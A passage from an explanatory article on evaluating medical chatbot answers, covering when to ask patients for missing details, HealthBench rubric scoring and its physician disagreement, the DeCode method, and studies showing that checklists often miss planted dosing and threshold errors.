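This part doesn't need an LLM. Once the facts and the rule are in a fixed format, a few lines of code can calculate the lowest and highest possible totals without assuming a weight. An LLM might still misread the rule when converting it from the label, but a pharmacist could check each rule once, and the program could use it for every patient.

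### What to do when the verdict is "unknown"

A chatbot can put the missing condition into its answer. It could tell the 83-year-old man to take 5 mg twice a day if he weighs more than 60 kg and 2.5 mg twice a day if he weighs 60 kg or less. This answer is right whatever he weighs, and he doesn't have to send another message. But this works only for conditions that patients can check, and many people don't know their eGFR. It also becomes unwieldy when several facts are missing, since $k$ unknown yes-or-no conditions can produce up to $2^k$ cases.

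Sometimes the chatbot should decline to give a dose and send the person to a doctor or pharmacist. For example, the US label for apixaban gives no dose for patients with moderate liver disease, so the chatbot could not arrive at one by asking more questions.

The remaining option is to ask the patient for the missing details. In their study of an invented patient, a young woman who takes an acne drug and thinks she may be pregnant, Ryan and colleagues also tested whether an LLM would identify what she had left out. Her first message mentioned only "acne capsules", without saying whether they were isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The researchers gave this message to GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM and asked what other information they would need. GPT-4o listed seven topics, including details of the acne drug. OpenBioLLM listed six, including a missed period and contraception,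 but not the drug. The patient then named isotretinoin in a revised message.

GPT-4o's answer to the new message still contained a serious contradiction. It advised her in one place to stop isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, and in another to stop immediately. The pharmacists thought she should stop without waiting for a test. A separate prompt that asked for contradictions in the answer did not reveal this one. The verdicts on single claims would not have alerted her either, because both LLMs marked every claim they found as true and the pharmacists marked all of theirs as true or mostly true.

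The study covers one invented patient and a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it shows only that asking can help. People also had to choose what to add. GPT-4o's list was 279 words long, and the invented patient added only one detail from it, after a co-author who had been treated for acne raised the drug's possible harm. Someone else might have answered a less important question.

Developers can also train a model to notice gaps without being asked. In *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an LLM write 100,000 medical questions that varied in seven ways, including whether the user left out details. The model being trained answered each question, then reviewed its answer for missing patient facts, poor communication and safety risks. A review might note, for example, that the answer should have asked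 about the patient's current medicines. The model rewrote its answers based on these reviews, and the researchers trained it on the new versions.

On HealthBench, a test that grades whole answers against physicians' checklists, the method raised the score of Qwen3-32B by 17.7 percentage points, to 63.8%. Before the self-review, the model had learned from the answers of a larger one, GPT-OSS 120B, which accounts for some of the gain. But the larger model scored only 57.6%, so copying its answers is unlikely to explain all of it.

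A test that allows a model only one reply cannot show whether it asks good questions and uses what it learns. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) therefore had nine LLMs act as doctors for 366 simulated patients, who could withhold information. GPT-5, one of the best in the test, scored only 60% to 70% on core medical competence and on patient safety. These scores are rough because LLMs also played the patients and graded the conversations.

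Asking has costs too. The patient has to read the question, find the answer and write back, and some people will give up or go to a chatbot that simply answers. Watanabe and colleagues warn that excessive abstention can delay treatment and lead to unnecessary tests. As a rough guide, a question is worth asking if

$$\pi h > k$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the reply changes the advice, $h$ the harm this would prevent, and $k$ the cost of asking. For a man of 72 with a creatinine of 1.1, $\pi$ is zero, because no weight would change his dose of apixaban. For the woman with the acne capsules, $h$ is very large, but so is the cost of a delay. A good first reply would tell her to stop at once if the capsules contain isotretinoin and ask for their name in the same message.

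### Grading the whole answer against a checklist

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does not split the answer at all. It contains 5,000 conversations, for which 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote checklists (also called rubrics) of what a good answer should and should not contain. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, describe the scoring. Each item on a checklist is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an LLM decides which items the answer meets. The score is

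$$\frac{\sum_{i \in M} w_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the value of item $i$ and $M$ the set of items that the answer meets.

A hypothetical checklist for the metformin question could give 8 points for advising against metformin at an eGFR of 27, 4 for suggesting that the person discuss other drugs with a doctor, and 3 for explaining what the eGFR means, and take off 10 for giving a starting dose. The chatbot's answer scored 7/7 when a verifier checked it claim by claim, but it would score −10/15, or about −67%, on this checklist.

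The checklist catches the error because its writer knew the patient's eGFR and what a good answer should include. Developers can use HealthBench to compare models before release, but when a patient asks a new question, no one has written a checklist for it.

Physicians sometimes disagree on whether an answer meets an item. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, while 81.8% was specific to the individual case. The physicians' specialties and the benchmark's own labels did not explain this case-specific variation.

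Ko, Tsai and Peng (2026) used HealthBench to test DeCode, a method for fitting answers to patients. An LLM works in stages. One stage extracts the user's background and needs, such as age, occupation and living conditions, and another collects symptoms, possible causes and warning signs. The LLM then plans what to include, avoid and ask, and writes the answer. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's o3 with and without DeCode, on the full benchmark and on its 1,000 hardest conversations.

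| Measure | Full set: o3 alone → with DeCode | Hard set: o3 alone → with DeCode |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 57.8% → 67.8% | 28.4% → 49.8% |
| Accuracy | 66.4% → 72.5% | 45.6% → 54.3% |
| Completeness | 59.5% → 74.0% | 30.7% → 58.8% |
| Context awareness | 41.7% → 53.4% | 4.0% → 40.5% |
| Communication quality | 68.1% → 61.9% | 55.5% → 54.2% |

On the hard set, o3 alone scored almost zero for context awareness, so much of its difficulty there was in fitting the answer to the person. DeCode helped with this but made some answers too detailed. GPT-5.2's communication quality score on the hard set fell from 68.0% to 54.8% with DeCode. Longer answers are also more likely to meet checklist items, which may explain part of the gain in completeness. DeCode does something like step 1 of the procedure for testing applicability, but it doesn't compare the patient's facts with a drug label.

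### What checklists miss

To test whether checklists catch errors, Farrow and colleagues added one error at a time to answers from o3. They defined 13 types of error, and a second LLM made each change without altering the rest of the answer. Clinical reviewers assessed a sample of the original and altered answers, and in 80.3% of their judgements they thought the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then graded both versions of each answer with the checklists of HealthBench, LiveMedBench and HealthBench Professional, a newer set of questions from physicians.

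On HealthBench, the version with the error scored lower in only 31.1% of pairs, the same in 57.7%, and higher in 11.2%. It scored lower even less often on the other two benchmarks, in 16.1% of pairs on LiveMedBench and 7.0% on HealthBench Professional. In one case, multiplying a dose by a hundred barely changed the score.

The next table shows how often the checklist penalized the errors that bear most closely on the patient's circumstances.

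| Added error | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a treatment that is contraindicated for the patient | 56.7% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| Omits a critical step or safeguard | 33.6% | 16.9% | 9.6% |
| Extends a conclusion to too broad a group | 20.3% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Gives the wrong dose, frequency or timing | 19.9% | 8.9% | 3.6% |
| Gives the wrong threshold or target | 15.8% | 11.5% | 5.8% |

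HealthBench did best on contraindications, although that figure comes from only 44 pairs. A physician who writes a checklist for a pregnant woman is likely to think of drugs she must avoid, but cannot list every wrong dose that an answer might contain. Wrong thresholds matter especially here because many of the conditions that determine whether a claim applies to a patient are thresholds. If an answer put the lower limit for metformin at an eGFR of 20 instead of 30, the person with an eGFR of 27 would seem eligible.

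LiveMedBench was the only one of the three with more than 14 pairs for failure to ask for missing information. Its checklists gave the worse answer a lower score in 20.4% of 64 pairs. This result gives weak support for using such scores to judge whether a model asks when it should.

The comparison is limited because the researchers planted the errors, and errors that models make by themselves may be easier or harder to detect. Nobody had verified the original answers, so they could also contain mistakes. But each pair differed in a known way, so equal scores show that the grading did not reflect that difference.

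Farrow and colleagues also tried checking claims against web searches. They took 380 HealthBench pairs in which the original answer and the version with a planted error had tied, and used a program to split the answers into claims and look for evidence. The program extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the checklists had missed. However, it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those flags were right.

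Claim-by-claim checking can therefore make up for some of what checklists miss. It did particularly well on wrong doses, and a dose a hundred times too high is wrong for everyone. Advice to take isotretinoin for severe acne is harder to catch if the claim doesn't mention that the patient is pregnant.
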